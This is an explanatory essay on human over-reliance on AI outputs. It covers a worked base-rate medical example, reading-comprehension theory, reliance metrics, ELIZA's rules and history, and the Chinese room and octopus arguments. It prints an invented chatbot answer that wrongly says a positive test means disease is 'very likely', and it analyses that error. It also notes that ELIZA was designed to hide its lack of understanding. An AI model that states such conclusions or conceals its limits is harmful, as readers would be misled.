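# Relying on AI outputs without understanding them

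## Reading a sentence, understanding it, and relying on it

A person relies on an AI system when they act on its output, whether by taking advice, signing a letter, or just believing an answer. Much of that output is now text from large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude. The text is usually clear and grammatical, so almost anyone can read it. Understanding it is harder, and a reader who doesn't understand it is unlikely to notice a mistake. Over-reliance usually means accepting wrong outputs, or depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (Ziems, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists over-reliance and the loss of skills among the main questions about the people who use these models.

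Psychologists of reading, philosophers and researchers in human-computer interaction have each studied part of this problem. One medical example can connect their findings.

### One answer at three levels

Suppose someone takes a screening test for a disease, gets a positive result, and asks a chatbot what it means. The output is:

> The test detects 99% of cases and yours was positive, so you very likely have the disease.

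This example is invented, not the output of a real model. Current leading models normally solve this textbook problem, but people often make the same mistake, and the problem is small enough to analyze completely.

Two more facts settle the matter. The disease affects 1 in 1,000 of the people who take the test, and 5% of the people without the disease test positive anyway (the false-positive rate). Imagine that 100,000 people take the test. Of these, 100 have the disease, and the test detects 99 of them. The other 99,900 are healthy, and 5% of them, 4,995 people, also get a positive result. The chance that someone with a positive result is ill is therefore

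99 / (99 + 4,995) = 99 / 5,094 ≈ 0.019, or about 2%.

Bayes' theorem, the general rule for updating a probability on new evidence, gives the same figure: (0.99 × 0.001) / (0.99 × 0.001 + 0.05 × 0.999) ≈ 0.019. The test result has raised the chance of disease about twentyfold, from 0.1% to about 1.9%. That is a good reason for a second test, but disease is still far from "very likely".

How much of this a reader could notice depends on how deeply they read. *The role of knowledge in discourse comprehension* (Kintsch, 1988) and an earlier book by Kintsch and Teun van Dijk distinguish three levels at which a reader represents a text.

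The lowest level is the surface form, the exact words and grammar, and the chatbot's sentence has no faults there. According to the psychologists Graesser and Zwaan, readers mostly keep the surface form only for the clause they are processing, so the person with the test result will soon forget whether the word was "detects" or "catches".

The textbase comes next. It consists of the statements in the text, apart from their exact wording, plus the few inferences needed to connect them. Here the statements are that the test finds 99% of cases, that this person tested positive, and that this person very likely has the disease. The textbase also includes the link marked by "so", which presents the third statement as following from the first two. The reader has to infer that "yours" means their own test result and that "the disease" is the one the test looks for, but both inferences are easy.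 A reader with a good textbase can accurately repeat the answer to a spouse, translate it and pass a quiz on it, but they will also reproduce its mistake.

The third level is the situation model. The psychologist Morton Ann Gernsbacher quotes van Dijk and Kintsch's definition of it as a representation of "the events, actions, persons, and in general the situation" that a text is about. According to AURA Lab's *Model of Text Comprehension*, readers build it by combining the textbase with what they already know. In this case, a useful situation model includes many healthy people, a few ill ones, and a test that produces positives from both groups. The chatbot's sentence mentions neither the size of the groups nor the false-positive rate, so readers can think to ask about them only if they already know such things exist.

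A reader can catch the error only at this level. The grammar is fine, the statements do not contradict each other, and the first two are true. The error is in the "so", and to see it the reader has to compare the sentence with something it leaves out. Someone might instead reject the answer because a doctor gave them a different figure or because they distrust chatbots. They would be right to reject it, but they wouldn't know where the reasoning failed. The reader also needs a good situation model. A common bad one contains a single patient and a machine that is right 99% of the time, and the chatbot's conclusion follows from that model.

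### What a true belief leaves out

If the output is instead the correct answer, that the chance is about 2% because the disease is rare, a reader who believes it has a true belief. Most philosophers would grant that the reader knows it if the source is reliable, but this doesn't mean the reader understands why it is true.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the difference between knowledge and understanding with everyday cases. One person can give another the knowledge that a train arrives at 4:15 just by telling them, but a teacher who explains how type 2 diabetes works has no such guarantee that her students will grasp what she grasps. The philosopher Alison Hills points out that being told the reason for a claim doesn't guarantee understanding either. Someone can accept on another's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to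 the very needy, yet have only a dim sense of how the two claims connect. On Hills's account, they lack control over the connection, meaning the ability to work with it.

Hills's 2016 paper *Understanding Why* breaks this control down into six abilities. Applied to the medical test, someone who understands why the chance is only 2% can:

1. follow another person's explanation of it;
2. explain it in their own words;
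3. conclude, on learning that the disease is rare and false positives are not, that one positive result leaves illness unlikely;
4. draw the matching conclusion in a similar case with different facts;
5. supply the right reason when given only the 2% figure;
6. supply the right reason in a similar case, for instance why most of the bags that a good airport scanner flags contain no weapon.

A reader could fake several of these by memorising a paragraph, but the fourth is harder to fake. If doctors give the same test only to patients with symptoms, of whom one in ten has the disease, then 1,000 such patients will produce 99 true positives and 45 false ones, and the chance of disease after a positive result rises to about 69%. In the original population, raising the test's detection rate from 99% to 100% moves the chance only from 1.94% to 1.96%, while cutting the false-positive rate from 5%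 to 0.1% moves it to about 50%. A reader who can vary the facts will quickly find that the detection rate, which opens the chatbot's answer, hardly affects the conclusion.

Philosophers disagree about how special these abilities are. In *Understanding: not know-how*, Emily Sullivan accepts that understanding why something is so involves constructing explanations and drawing conclusions, but argues that ordinary knowledge already involves abilities of the same kind. This dispute is about how to classify understanding, so Hills's list can still be used to test whether someone has it.

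Philosophers also disagree about whether one person can give another understanding just by telling them something. Hills thinks this is difficult or impossible because skills in general do not transfer that way. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy offers a counterexample in which someone late for a meeting explains by saying "traffic", and the listener seems to understand at once. Defenders of this view add that the listener must already have the right concepts. With that condition, the two sides expect much the same thing in the medical case. A reader who knows about base rates, meaning how common a condition is before anyone tests for it, can get the whole point from "because the disease is rare", while a reader who does not will get only the correct number.

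### How the sentence gets written, and why it reads as true

A language model produces text one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model is a large mathematical function, typically with billions of adjustable numbers. It takes in all the text so far and computes how likely each token in its vocabulary is to come next. After "so you very likely have the", for example, "disease" would get a high probability and "piano" almost none. Software picks a token, often partly at random, adds it to the text, and runs the function again, repeating this until it picks a token that marks the end. Developers set the numbers by training the function to predict the next token across an enormous collection of text, and then train it further to favour answers that people prefer or that a program can check. A model trained this way can answer hard questions correctly, especially when it first generates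 intermediate steps (a chain of thought). But nearly all of the training text is grammatical, while the truth of a sentence depends on facts outside it, so a model can write a false sentence as fluently as a true one, and a reader cannot tell them apart by the prose.

Still, people are more likely to believe a statement that is easy to read. Psychologists call the ease with which someone takes in information processing fluency. In 1999 Rolf Reber and Norbert Schwarz showed people short statements such as "Osorno is in Chile", some in colours that were easy to read against the background and some in colours that were harder to read. People judged the easily read statements true somewhat more often. Repeating a statement has a similar effect. The usual explanation is that people who cannot check a claim rely on cues such as ease. This is fairly sensible, because familiar claims and claims that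 fit with what one knows are easier to take in. People go wrong when they treat ease that came from the colour of the letters as a sign that the statement is true. These were quick judgements about trivia, so they show that ease can make people more inclined to believe a statement, but not that a patient will believe any well-written diagnosis. With a chatbot, ease is a very weak cue to truth because nearly every answer reads well.

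Readers can also mistake ease of reading for understanding. The philosopher of science Carl Hempel warned in the 1960s that a poor explanation can still give the questioner "a sense of having attained some understanding". Henk de Regt later argued that this feeling is neither necessary nor sufficient for actual understanding. The psychologist Frank Keil's work shows that people often think they understand how a helicopter gets its lift, or how the pedals drive a bicycle, when they are quite wrong. A reader who feels that the chatbot's sentence makes sense may only be noticing that its textbase is coherent.

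### Over-reliance, under-reliance and automation bias

Reliance is a behavior, unlike trust, which is an attitude. Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, give the example of a bank client who may distrust an adviser and still decide that following the advice is the best option available. Surveys of people's trust in a system therefore do not measure how they will use it.

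Over-reliance in a single case means accepting an AI output that is wrong. The patient who believes the chatbot's "very likely" over-relies on it. In a broader sense, over-reliance means depending on a system more than its reliability warrants. An accountant who files every figure from a tool that is right nine times in ten over-relies on the tool, even on a day when all the figures are correct. Under-reliance means rejecting or ignoring an output that is right, as when the patient gets the correct 2% and refuses to believe it.

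Automation bias is people's tendency to favour an automated system's suggestion over other evidence, including their own. It is one of several causes of over-reliance. Much of the early research concerned aircraft cockpits. In one experiment, all of the pilots who received a false automated alert to shut down an engine did so, although the same pilots insisted in interviews that they would never shut down an engine on such an alert and would only reduce its power to idle. The bias can also lead operators to assume that nothing is wrong when a system fails to raise an alarm.

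Judging each output on its merits helps only when a person can detect the system's errors. Schemmer and colleagues, following earlier work on automation, point out that if the errors are random, with no pattern the person could detect, the best approach is a blanket policy of always following the system if it is better than the person on average and never following it if it is worse. Whether errors are detectable depends on the reader. The flaw in the medical answer is plain to a reader who knows about false positives, but a reader who doesn't will miss it and may well do best with a blanket policy, provided they have some sound way of knowing how reliable the chatbot is.

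Schemmer and colleagues measure how well people discriminate by asking them to decide twice, once alone and once after seeing the AI's advice. They then compute two rates, using only the cases where the person's first answer differs from the advice.

- **Relative AI reliance:** of the cases where the person was wrong and the AI right, the share in which the person switched to the right answer.
- **Relative self-reliance:** of the cases where the person was right and the AI wrong, the share in which the person held firm.

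Take 100 invented yes-or-no decisions by one person.

| Person's first answer | AI's advice | Decisions | Final answer right | Final answer wrong |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | Right | 50 | 50 | 0 |
| Wrong | Wrong | 10 | 0 | 10 |
| Wrong | Right | 25 | 15 | 10 |
| Right | Wrong | 15 | 6 | 9 |
| **Total** | | **100** | **71** | **29** |

Relative AI reliance is 15 out of 25, or 60%, and the 10 failures to switch are under-reliance. Relative self-reliance is 6 out of 15, or 40%, and the 9 failures to hold firm are over-reliance.

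The advice raises the person's score from 65 to 71, but the AI alone scores 75. When the two disagreed, the person switched to the AI's answer in 60% of the cases where it was right (15 of 25) and kept their own answer in 40% of the cases where it was wrong (6 of 15). Switching at random 60% of the time would have done as well on average. Whenever these two rates add up to 100%, the person's switching has no connection with who was right, and the whole gain comes from the AI being right more often when they disagree. Someone with 80% on both rates would finish with 82 right answers. Schemmer and colleagues reserve the term "appropriate reliance" for results like this, which are better than either the person or the AI could reach alone.

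Their own experiment did not produce one. They recruited 200 people online, each of whom classified 16 hotel reviews as genuine or fake, first alone and then with advice from a support vector machine, a classifier far simpler than a language model. The classifier was 86% accurate in general, but the researchers picked the reviews so that it was right on exactly half. Among people who saw only the advice, relative AI reliance was 29.6% and relative self-reliance was 71.9%. Schemmer and colleagues took the second figure as a sign that people could tell when the advice was wrong. But participants switched in 29.6% of cases when they should have and in 28.1% when they should not have, which suggests that they could barely tell the difference. They mostly kept their first answer. A second group also saw highlighting on the words that had influenced the classifier. Their rates were 38.9% and 69.5%,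 so they distinguished right advice from wrong to some extent, though not by much.

People sometimes hold firm much less often than in that experiment. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), participants overrode wrong AI advice only 40.0% of the time when it came without an explanation. Rates from different experiments may not be comparable, though, because researchers don't all count the same cases. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (Raees and Papangelis, 2026) reviewed 22 studies. Ten used Schemmer and colleagues' approach, and ten used an older one that counts any wrong final answer after wrong advice as over-reliance. For the same behaviour in the table above, the older count gives 19 out of 25, or 76%, because it includes the 10 cases where the person was already wrong and the AI agreed. The newer count leaves those cases out and gives 9 out of 15, or 60%.

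A bigger limitation is that the two rates can be calculated only if people answer before seeing any advice. Raees and Papangelis found that 20 of the 22 studies had people do this. Someone who types a question into a chatbot has often formed no view at all, so they have no answer to switch from or keep. Because the laboratory procedure makes people think first, it may understate how readily they accept answers elsewhere.

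### Three separate questions

The reliance measures also record only whether people reach the right answer. A patient who dismisses the chatbot's "very likely" because they feel well counts as correctly self-reliant, even though they understand the test no better than before. Discussions of AI often conflate three questions that have independent answers.

**Whether the output is correct** depends on what it says and on the facts. For the medical test, it depends on arithmetic and two facts about the disease, regardless of who or what produced the sentence.

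A good score does not settle whether a model understands a sentence. In *Machine understanding*, Chen, Grimm and colleagues imagine two systems that predict how far an object falls in a given time. One looks the answer up in a table of past measurements and gets 83% of a set of questions right. The other computes it from Newton's formula, which ignores air resistance, and gets 76%. But only the formula represents how distance depends on time and can handle a time nobody has measured. There is a long-running dispute about whether language models resemble the table or the formula, and whether either should count as understanding.

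**Does the reader understand it?** This has to be tested on the reader, by asking them to explain the 2% or to work out what changes if the prevalence is one in ten. They could fail both tests even if the answer was correct and came from a model that understood medicine perfectly.

Chen and colleagues also allow for treating a person and a model as one system and asking what the pair understands, which may be sensible for some purposes. The pair might explain the test result very well, with the model supplying the explanation and the person reading it out. But the patient, not the pair, has to agree to a treatment or refuse it. Epistemic autonomy is a person's capacity to form, assess and answer for their own beliefs, so here it concerns what the patient can do when someone asks why they believe they are ill.

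## ELIZA: users who credited a pattern-matching program with understanding

People disagree about how much modern language models understand. ELIZA, usually considered the first chatbot, is easier to judge because its rules fit on a few printed pages and a patient reader can carry them out by hand. Joseph Weizenbaum, a computer scientist at MIT, wrote it between 1964 and 1966. Users typed sentences on a typewriter connected to a shared computer, and the program typed replies. According to Weizenbaum, some users came to believe that it understood them.

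ELIZA needed a script, a separate file of keywords and rules, to hold a conversation. The famous script, DOCTOR, imitated psychotherapists of Carl Rogers's school, who often reflect a client's statements back to them. Weizenbaum (1966) explained in *ELIZA* that a psychiatrist is one of the few people who can pretend to know almost nothing about the world. If a patient mentions a long boat ride and the psychiatrist replies "Tell me about boats", the patient assumes that the psychiatrist has a purpose in asking.

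### One sentence through the rules

In the sample conversation Weizenbaum published, the user types "Well, my boyfriend made me come here." A reader can work out ELIZA's reply from the script printed in the same paper.

1. The program scans the sentence from left to right for keywords, each of which has a rank. At a comma or full stop, it deletes everything before the mark if it has found no keyword yet, and everything after the mark otherwise. "Well" is not a keyword, so it disappears. "My" is a keyword of rank 2, and nothing else in the sentence competes with it.
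2. During the same scan, the program swaps the pronouns. "My" becomes "your" and "me" becomes "you", which leaves "your boyfriend made you come here".
3. The program tries the decomposition rules for "my" in order. The first requires a family word such as "mother" somewhere after "your", and "boyfriend" is not on the script's list of family words. The second is (0 YOUR 0), where each 0 stands for any number of words. It matches, and splits the sentence into an empty first part, "your", and "boyfriend made you come here".
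4. The program inserts the pieces in a reassembly template. This rule has four templates, which the program uses in rotation. The first is (YOUR 3), meaning the word "your" followed by the third piece, so the reply is YOUR BOYFRIEND MADE YOU COME HERE.

When a sentence contains several keywords, the program uses the highest-ranked one to choose its reply. Weizenbaum's example is "I know everybody laughed at me". If the program used "I", it might only repeat that the user knows everybody laughed at them. Because "everybody" has a higher rank, it can instead ask who in particular the user is thinking of.

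If a sentence contains no keyword, the program usually prints a stock phrase, such as PLEASE GO ON or I AM NOT SURE I UNDERSTAND YOU FULLY. It can also return to an earlier remark, because whenever "my" is the top keyword, it fills a second template with the user's words and stores the result in a queue. At the end of the sample conversation, the user types just "Bullies," and the program prints a question about whether that has anything to do with the boyfriend making the user come here.

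The program had generated this question, which looks like a therapist's insight about the boyfriend, twelve inputs earlier, before the user mentioned bullies or a frightened father. It printed the question because it was the oldest in the queue, and would have given the same reply if the user had typed "Teapots".

The program keeps nothing from the conversation except the queue and a record of which templates it has used. It has no representation of the boyfriend as a person, of "made" as pressure, or of "here" as a place. "My umbrella made me come here" would go through the same steps. The program works on the surface form of the sentence, and the user supplies the textbase and the situation model.

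Weizenbaum pointed out that the script contained some assumptions about the world, for instance that people who say "everybody" usually have someone specific in mind. But these were his own assumptions, and the program could use them only to choose a reply. He judged understanding by whether a listener can draw valid conclusions from what they hear. ELIZA had no way to compare a user's remark that he was unmarried with a later mention of his wife, but Weizenbaum wanted a later version to infer from the two that the user might be widowed or divorced.

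### What users did, and how good the evidence is

Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that some people had been "very hard to convince" that ELIZA was not human, but he did not say how many people had tried it or how many of them were hard to convince. In the best-known story, which Smithsonian Magazine's *Why the Computer Scientist Behind the World's First Chatbot Dedicated His Life* attributes to his later recollections, his secretary asked him to leave the room so she could continue her conversation in private. He added in his 1976 book that she had watched him work on the program for months and so must have known what it was. He also recalled that people accused him of spying when he suggested examining their conversations. Some later versions merge the two stories and say the secretary was outraged to learn that he could read the logs.

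These are one man's recollections, and he published the fullest version ten years later in a book warning about computers. The secretary left no known account of her own. She may have made her request because she had typed something personal and didn't want her employer to read it, which is a simpler explanation than a belief that the program understood her. If the story is accurate, it shows that she wanted to continue the conversation, but not what she thought she was talking to.

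The evidence about psychiatrists is better because they published their proposals. Kenneth Colby, a psychiatrist at Stanford who had advised Weizenbaum on earlier work, built a similar program with two colleagues. They wrote in 1966 that, after further development, a computer might treat several hundred patients an hour and relieve a shortage of therapists. They expected human therapists to remain involved. The proposal appalled Weizenbaum, but Colby's group knew how such programs worked and hoped that a conversation could help a patient even if the program understood none of it.

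In his 1966 paper, Weizenbaum suggested making ELIZA's replies gradually worse to find the point at which people stopped believing that a human was typing. Shrager (2024), in *ELIZA Reinterpreted*, argues that Weizenbaum built the program mainly as a platform for such research. Shrager cites an unpublished outline, signed by Weizenbaum, about conversations in which people feel understood although the listener has understood only a fragment of what they said. As far as anyone knows, Weizenbaum never ran the experiments. Psychiatric researchers at Massachusetts General Hospital did use ELIZA in 1967 to study two-person communication, and reported that its plausible conversations often led to disputes over whether the computer was intelligent.

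### Which judgements Weizenbaum wanted to keep from machines

In his 1976 book, *Computer Power and Human Reason*, Weizenbaum argued that people should not let computers make legal or psychiatric decisions. He accepted that computers might one day be able to make them, and that some of the decisions might be correct, so his objection also applies to machines more capable than ELIZA.

Weizenbaum distinguished deciding, which a machine can do by calculation, from choosing, which draws on a person's values and experience. A judge or therapist has a body, was once a child, and has lived among other people. A computer has none of this history, so he thought any intelligence it acquired would be alien to human concerns, and even its correct decisions about people would rest on grounds no one should accept. He considered psychotherapy by computer wrong in itself because it replaced a relationship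 that requires respect and understanding between people.

John McCarthy, the computer scientist who coined the term "artificial intelligence", replied in a hostile review that using programs as therapists would be moral if they cured people, though he doubted that computer science was ready. This is a serious objection to the argument from alien grounds. Patients reasonably take some medicines that nobody fully understands, because trials show that they help. It is hard to see why a treatment that works should be unacceptable only because it consists of words from a machine. Weizenbaum could answer that patients go to therapy partly to be understood by someone. That may be true of some patients, but others may only want relief from a symptom such as poor sleep.

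The book's second argument, about responsibility, fares better. Weizenbaum described large programs that many people had patched over the years until nobody understood them, although the organisations that used them could no longer manage without them. Officials who followed such a program's output were still called the decision-makers but could not explain the decisions. He had raised this worry in 1966, when he wrote that the person responsible for acting on a computer's output constantly has to judge whether to believe it. Improving the program's accuracy does not fully answer the argument. A judge owes a convicted person reasons for the sentence, and a judge who can only report the computer's recommendation has no reasons to give, even if the sentence is right.

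### What the recovered source code changed

For decades, almost everyone who used "ELIZA" was using an imitation of Weizenbaum's program. His paper included the DOCTOR script but not the program's code. Soon after it appeared, Bernie Cosell, a programmer at the company Bolt Beranek and Newman, wrote an imitation in the language Lisp, and it spread through universities on the ARPANET, the forerunner of the internet. In 1977 the magazine *Creative Computing* printed another imitation, a couple of pages long, which owners of early home computers could type in.

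In 2021 Jeff Shrager, who had written that home-computer version, and the MIT archivist Myles Crowley found a printout of the original code among Weizenbaum's papers. The code was 411 lines long, according to Software Heritage's *ELIZA*. In *ELIZA Reanimated*, Lane, Hay and colleagues (2025) describe how they got the code working on an emulator, a program that reproduces the behaviour of the original IBM computer. They typed in most of the faded printout and its supporting code, wrote several missing functions and corrected a one-character error. On December 21, 2024, the program held its first conversation in about sixty years.

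The team then typed in the user's side of the 1966 conversation. The program gave the published replies except in two places, where the recovered version lacked a feature that the paper describes. Weizenbaum edited other conversations in the archive by hand, but the rerun makes it unlikely that he improved the published one. It cannot show how typical that conversation was. The team also found that typing a number, as in "you are 999 today", made the program crash.

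The archive also shows that ELIZA did more than imitate a therapist. Berry, Ciston and colleagues (2025), several of whom worked on the restoration, count at least five versions of the program and list other scripts, including one for teaching mathematics. The recovered code also has a teaching mode, which the 1966 paper barely mentions. A user could type a plus sign, inspect and rewrite the rules for a keyword, and return to the conversation. Anyone who used this mode would have seen that the replies came from those rules.

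Hay concludes from early drafts of the DOCTOR script that Weizenbaum gradually got better at hiding the program's lack of understanding. Weizenbaum wrote in 1966 that concealment had been one of ELIZA's main objectives, and that a program meant for real communication would have to reveal its misunderstandings so the user could correct them.

### How much the "ELIZA effect" explains

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter later popularised the name "ELIZA effect" for what Weizenbaum had described. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) defines it as reading more understanding, empathy or intelligence into a program than its mechanisms justify. *LLMorphism* (2026) suggests that this happens because people tend to assume there is a mind behind any text that responds to them, since through most of history only people produced open-ended, relevant language.

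If this is right, people's impressions should depend on how well the replies fit the conversation, and very little on how the program produces them. The impressions should also fade when the replies stop making sense. ELIZA's reception roughly fits both predictions. Weizenbaum also predicted that once someone explains a program in plain language, "its magic crumbles away", but the evidence for that is weaker. His secretary knew she was typing to a program, although she may not have known its rules. The hobbyists of 1977 had to type the rules in themselves, and they still talked to the program.

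Weizenbaum wrote in 1976 that brief exposure to ELIZA could cause "powerful delusional thinking in quite normal people". The sociologist Harold Garfinkel, who worked with ELIZA in the late 1960s, saw people filling gaps as they do in every conversation. In an earlier demonstration, he had invited ten undergraduates to ask a counsellor in another room yes-or-no questions about their personal problems. The answers were random, but the students found sense in them, sometimes by waiting for a later answer to clear up an earlier one. They thought a human was answering, so they were not misjudging a machine.

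People can do the same with a program while knowing what it is. A user who reads "WHAT ELSE COMES TO MIND WHEN YOU THINK OF YOUR FATHER" may remember something important, and the memory is real even though a template produced the question. The user is mistaken only if they conclude that the program knows something about their father.

It is harder to tell when someone credits a current language model with too much understanding than it was with ELIZA, whose mechanisms gave no reason to credit it with any. Language models often draw correct conclusions from what users tell them, so they regularly pass the test that Weizenbaum set and ELIZA failed. Current models can also follow a user who refers back to something said earlier, contrary to Shrager's 2024 remark that language models are "essentially as lost as ELIZA" when this happens. Whether passing such tests amounts to understanding is a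 separate dispute. John Searle argued that it does not, and he named ELIZA among the programs his argument covers.

The effect can still occur. *Chatbots Output Meaningful (but Problematic) Language* (2026) argues that ChatGPT's wording, taken at face value, can encourage users to misunderstand how it works and what it can do. But the effect does not explain all over-reliance, and it can occur without a user relying on any claim, since DOCTOR mostly asked questions and gave users little to believe or act on. A modern chatbot makes statements, and someone who has checked fifty of them on a subject and found forty-eight correct has good reason to expect the next one to be correct, whatever they think about machine minds. They can accept a wrong statement without imagining that the chatbot understands them. Similarly, the pilots who shut down an engine on a false alert presumably never thought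 that the alert system understood engines.

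## The Chinese room and the octopus: whether handling symbols amounts to understanding

In 1980 the philosopher John Searle chose a harder target than ELIZA, a program from Roger Schank's group at Yale that answered questions about short stories. In one story, a man orders a hamburger, is served one burned to a crisp, and storms out without paying. Schank's program stored general information about what happens in restaurants, so it could answer that the man didn't eat the hamburger, even though the story doesn't include that detail.

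Some researchers concluded that the program understood the story. In *Minds, Brains, and Programs*, Searle (1980) used "strong AI" for the view that a computer with the right program literally understands. He argued that no program could make a computer understand, however good its answers.

### The room

Searle imagined himself locked in a room with batches of Chinese writing, which he can't read. A rulebook in English tells him how to match the symbols by their shapes and which ones to hand back. The people outside call one batch "a story", another "questions", and the symbols he hands back "answers", but he doesn't know this. Eventually his answers are as good as a native speaker's. He also answers questions about stories in English, and to the people outside, both sets of answers look equally competent. Although he knows that the English stories are about hamburgers, he answers the Chinese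 questions without understanding any of the symbols.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Chinese Room Argument* reduces the reasoning to two premises and a conclusion:

1. If strong AI is true, there is a program for Chinese such that any system that runs it thereby comes to understand Chinese.
2. Searle could run that program without coming to understand Chinese.
3. Therefore, strong AI is false.

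In 1984 Searle added a more general reason. Programs handle symbols only by their form, while minds have thoughts about things, and he argued that form alone cannot make symbols about anything. He still believed that machines could think, since he considered the brain a machine. He also allowed that an artificial device with the brain's causal powers might understand, though not merely because it ran a program.

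The second premise depends on an intuition about the man at work, and several critics distrust that intuition. Paul and Patricia Churchland compared relying on it to waving a magnet in a dark room, seeing no glow, and concluding that light cannot consist of electromagnetic waves. The imagined task is also far beyond what a person could do. A small modern language model with 8 billion adjustable numbers needs roughly 16 billion arithmetic operations for each token. At one operation a second, without sleep, the man would need about 500 years to produce a single token. It is hard to be confident about whether such a process would amount to understanding.

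### Two replies, and Searle's answers

According to the most common objection, the systems reply, the man doesn't understand Chinese, but the system as a whole may. That system includes the man, the rulebook, the stored symbols and the scratch paper. Searle answered that the man could memorise everything, do the calculations in his head and leave the room. The system would then contain nothing outside him, and he still wouldn't know which symbol means "hamburger".

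This answer assumes that a person must understand whatever any process inside them understands. The philosopher Jack Copeland disputes this, pointing out that parts of our brains solve the equations we need to catch a cricket ball, even if we can't solve them ourselves. David Cole adds that if someone outside asks in Chinese "How tall are you?" or "What did you have for breakfast?", the answers won't be about Searle's height or breakfast. If anyone understands the questions, it is someone other than Searle, so his failure to understand them is little evidence that no one does.

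Searle thought such replies assume what they need to prove. The only reason to suppose a second mind exists is that the answers are good, and the dispute is about whether good answers are enough to show understanding. He has a point, but neither the man's ignorance nor the good answers settle whether anything in the room understands Chinese.

According to the robot reply, the room lacks understanding because it is isolated from the world. Most people know what a hamburger is because they have seen or eaten one, so a computer might understand the word if it controlled a robot with a camera and arms. Searle noted that accepting this reply already means abandoning strong AI, because understanding would then depend on contact with the world as well as on the program. He then imagined himself inside the robot. Some of the symbols he receives now come from the camera, and some that he hands out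 move the arms, but he doesn't know this and just has more symbols to match. Jerry Fodor, a philosopher who accepted much of Searle's case against programs alone, replied that a connection running through an ignorant man might be the wrong kind, and that other kinds could still produce understanding.

### The octopus

In *Climbing towards NLU*, Bender and Koller (2020) make a narrower claim than Searle's, limited to what a system can learn from text. They use "language model" for any system trained only to predict strings of characters or words. The leading models at the time were BERT and GPT-2, which researchers and journalists often described as understanding language.

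Bender and Koller start with a definition. Let E be the set of expressions in a language and I the set of communicative intents, meaning the things speakers use expressions to get across. Meaning is then a relation

M ⊆ E × I,

which is the set of pairs (e, i) such that a speaker can use expression e to evoke intent i. To understand an expression is to get from e to i. One such pair joins "Open the window!" to the wish that the listener open a particular window. "It's stuffy in here" can express the same wish, or just be a comment on the air. The listener therefore starts from the sentence's standing meaning, which is the same in every context, and uses the situation to guess what the speaker wants. Intents can concern abstract things such as bank accounts or imaginary worlds, but they always concern something other than the words.

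Bender and Koller illustrate the problem with a story. Two English speakers, A and B, live on separate desert islands and send each other messages through an underwater cable. A highly intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen the islands and knows no English, but it is excellent at detecting patterns and learns to predict B's replies. Then it cuts the cable and answers in B's place. It handles small talk well. When A sends instructions for a coconut catapult and asks how B's turned out, the octopus has no idea what a coconut is, but B used to answer similar messages with praise, so it sends "Cool idea, great job!" A may well be satisfied. Finally, a bear attacks A, who has only some sticks and asks how to make a weapon, and the octopus cannot help.

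The argument behind the story has four steps:

1. Meaning connects expressions with intents, which concern something outside language.
2. A system trained only on form receives expressions and never intents.
3. Expressions alone do not contain enough information to recover the connection.
4. Such a system therefore cannot learn meaning.

Some critics deny the first step, but most of the dispute is about the third. One of Bender and Koller's own examples shows why. They imagine a model trained on all the working Java code on the code-sharing site GitHub. They think it could not work out what a program would output, because it never observes one running. Colleagues objected that this code includes unit tests, which specify what a function should return for a given input. Bender and Koller agreed that a model could learn from these tests, but only if its developer had equipped it to recognise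 and interpret them.

It isn't clear why the developer would need to do this. Suppose a test specifies that add(2, 3) should equal 5. A model in training scores better if it predicts the 5, and a good way to predict such results across millions of different tests is to compute what the functions do. Ordinary prose, such as recipes, repair manuals and accident reports, also often records what followed from what. These examples don't prove that a model will learn from such text, but they do mean that the third step needs evidence.

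### What models seem to have learned

Critics who deny the first step often hold conceptual role semantics, the theory that a term gets its meaning from its connections with other terms. On this theory, a system could represent kiwis because it has a state linked in the right ways to "bird" and "flightless". Language models have clearly picked up a vast number of such links. The usual objection, from the cognitive scientist Stevan Harnad, is that nobody could learn Chinese from a dictionary written only in Chinese. This is persuasive for "coconut", which refers to something people can hold, but less so for "prime number", because someone who can correctly draw every inference about prime numbers doesn't seem to be missing any part of the term's meaning.

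Other evidence comes from inside the models. *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* (Queloz and Beckmann, 2026) brings together experiments in which researchers traced how a model reached its output. One examined a small model that other researchers had trained from scratch on Manhattan taxi routes, each written as an origin, a destination and a series of turns such as N, NW and E. The model nearly always produced legal turns but did much worse when those researchers forced detours on it, and they concluded that it was very far from having recovered the street map. Beckmann, Queloz and a colleague later found an accurate map of Manhattan in the model's internal states. They traced the errors to the mechanism that locates the taxi on the map, which works poorly on unfamiliar kinds of trips.

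This counts against the octopus argument's third step, since the model learned how the streets connect from strings alone. Bender and Koller could reply that nothing links the map to the real Manhattan, and that it would fit an identical city elsewhere equally well. That is true, but then the only disagreement left is whether meaning requires such a link.

In another experiment, researchers at Anthropic gave a full language model, Claude 3.5 Haiku, a description of a woman 30 weeks pregnant with high blood pressure, a headache, pain in the upper right abdomen and raised liver enzymes. They had it complete a sentence about which other symptom to ask about. Its top answer was visual disturbances, a good question because her symptoms suggest preeclampsia, a dangerous complication of pregnancy. The researchers found that the model reached this answer through an internal representation of preeclampsia,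 rather than through words that often appear together. Her symptoms activated that representation, which in turn activated representations of the condition's other symptoms. When the researchers suppressed the representation of preeclampsia, the top answer changed to decreased appetite, which fits a rival diagnosis involving the gallbladder or bile ducts.

Bender and Koller tried the bear emergency on GPT-2, which replied "You're not going to get away with this!" Models have since become much more capable, and a current one would give sensible advice. Mathematicians now use leading systems to prove famous open conjectures. In November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a computer-checked proof of the Riemann hypothesis that he had found with the company's model Claude. Claude can't have memorised the proof, because nobody had written one before.

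These achievements do not settle either argument. The octopus sees only text, whereas developers also train current systems on images, people's ratings, and the results of running code or checking proofs. Bender and Koller accept that a system might learn meaning from such additional data, so their argument doesn't apply to these systems and isn't refuted by their success. Searle assumed that the answers were perfect, so no achievement could refute him. But as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out, if systems use language as well as people in every context, and no test could reveal that they lack "real" understanding, then that lack makes no difference to anything we use language for.

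### When an answer takes the place of a judgement

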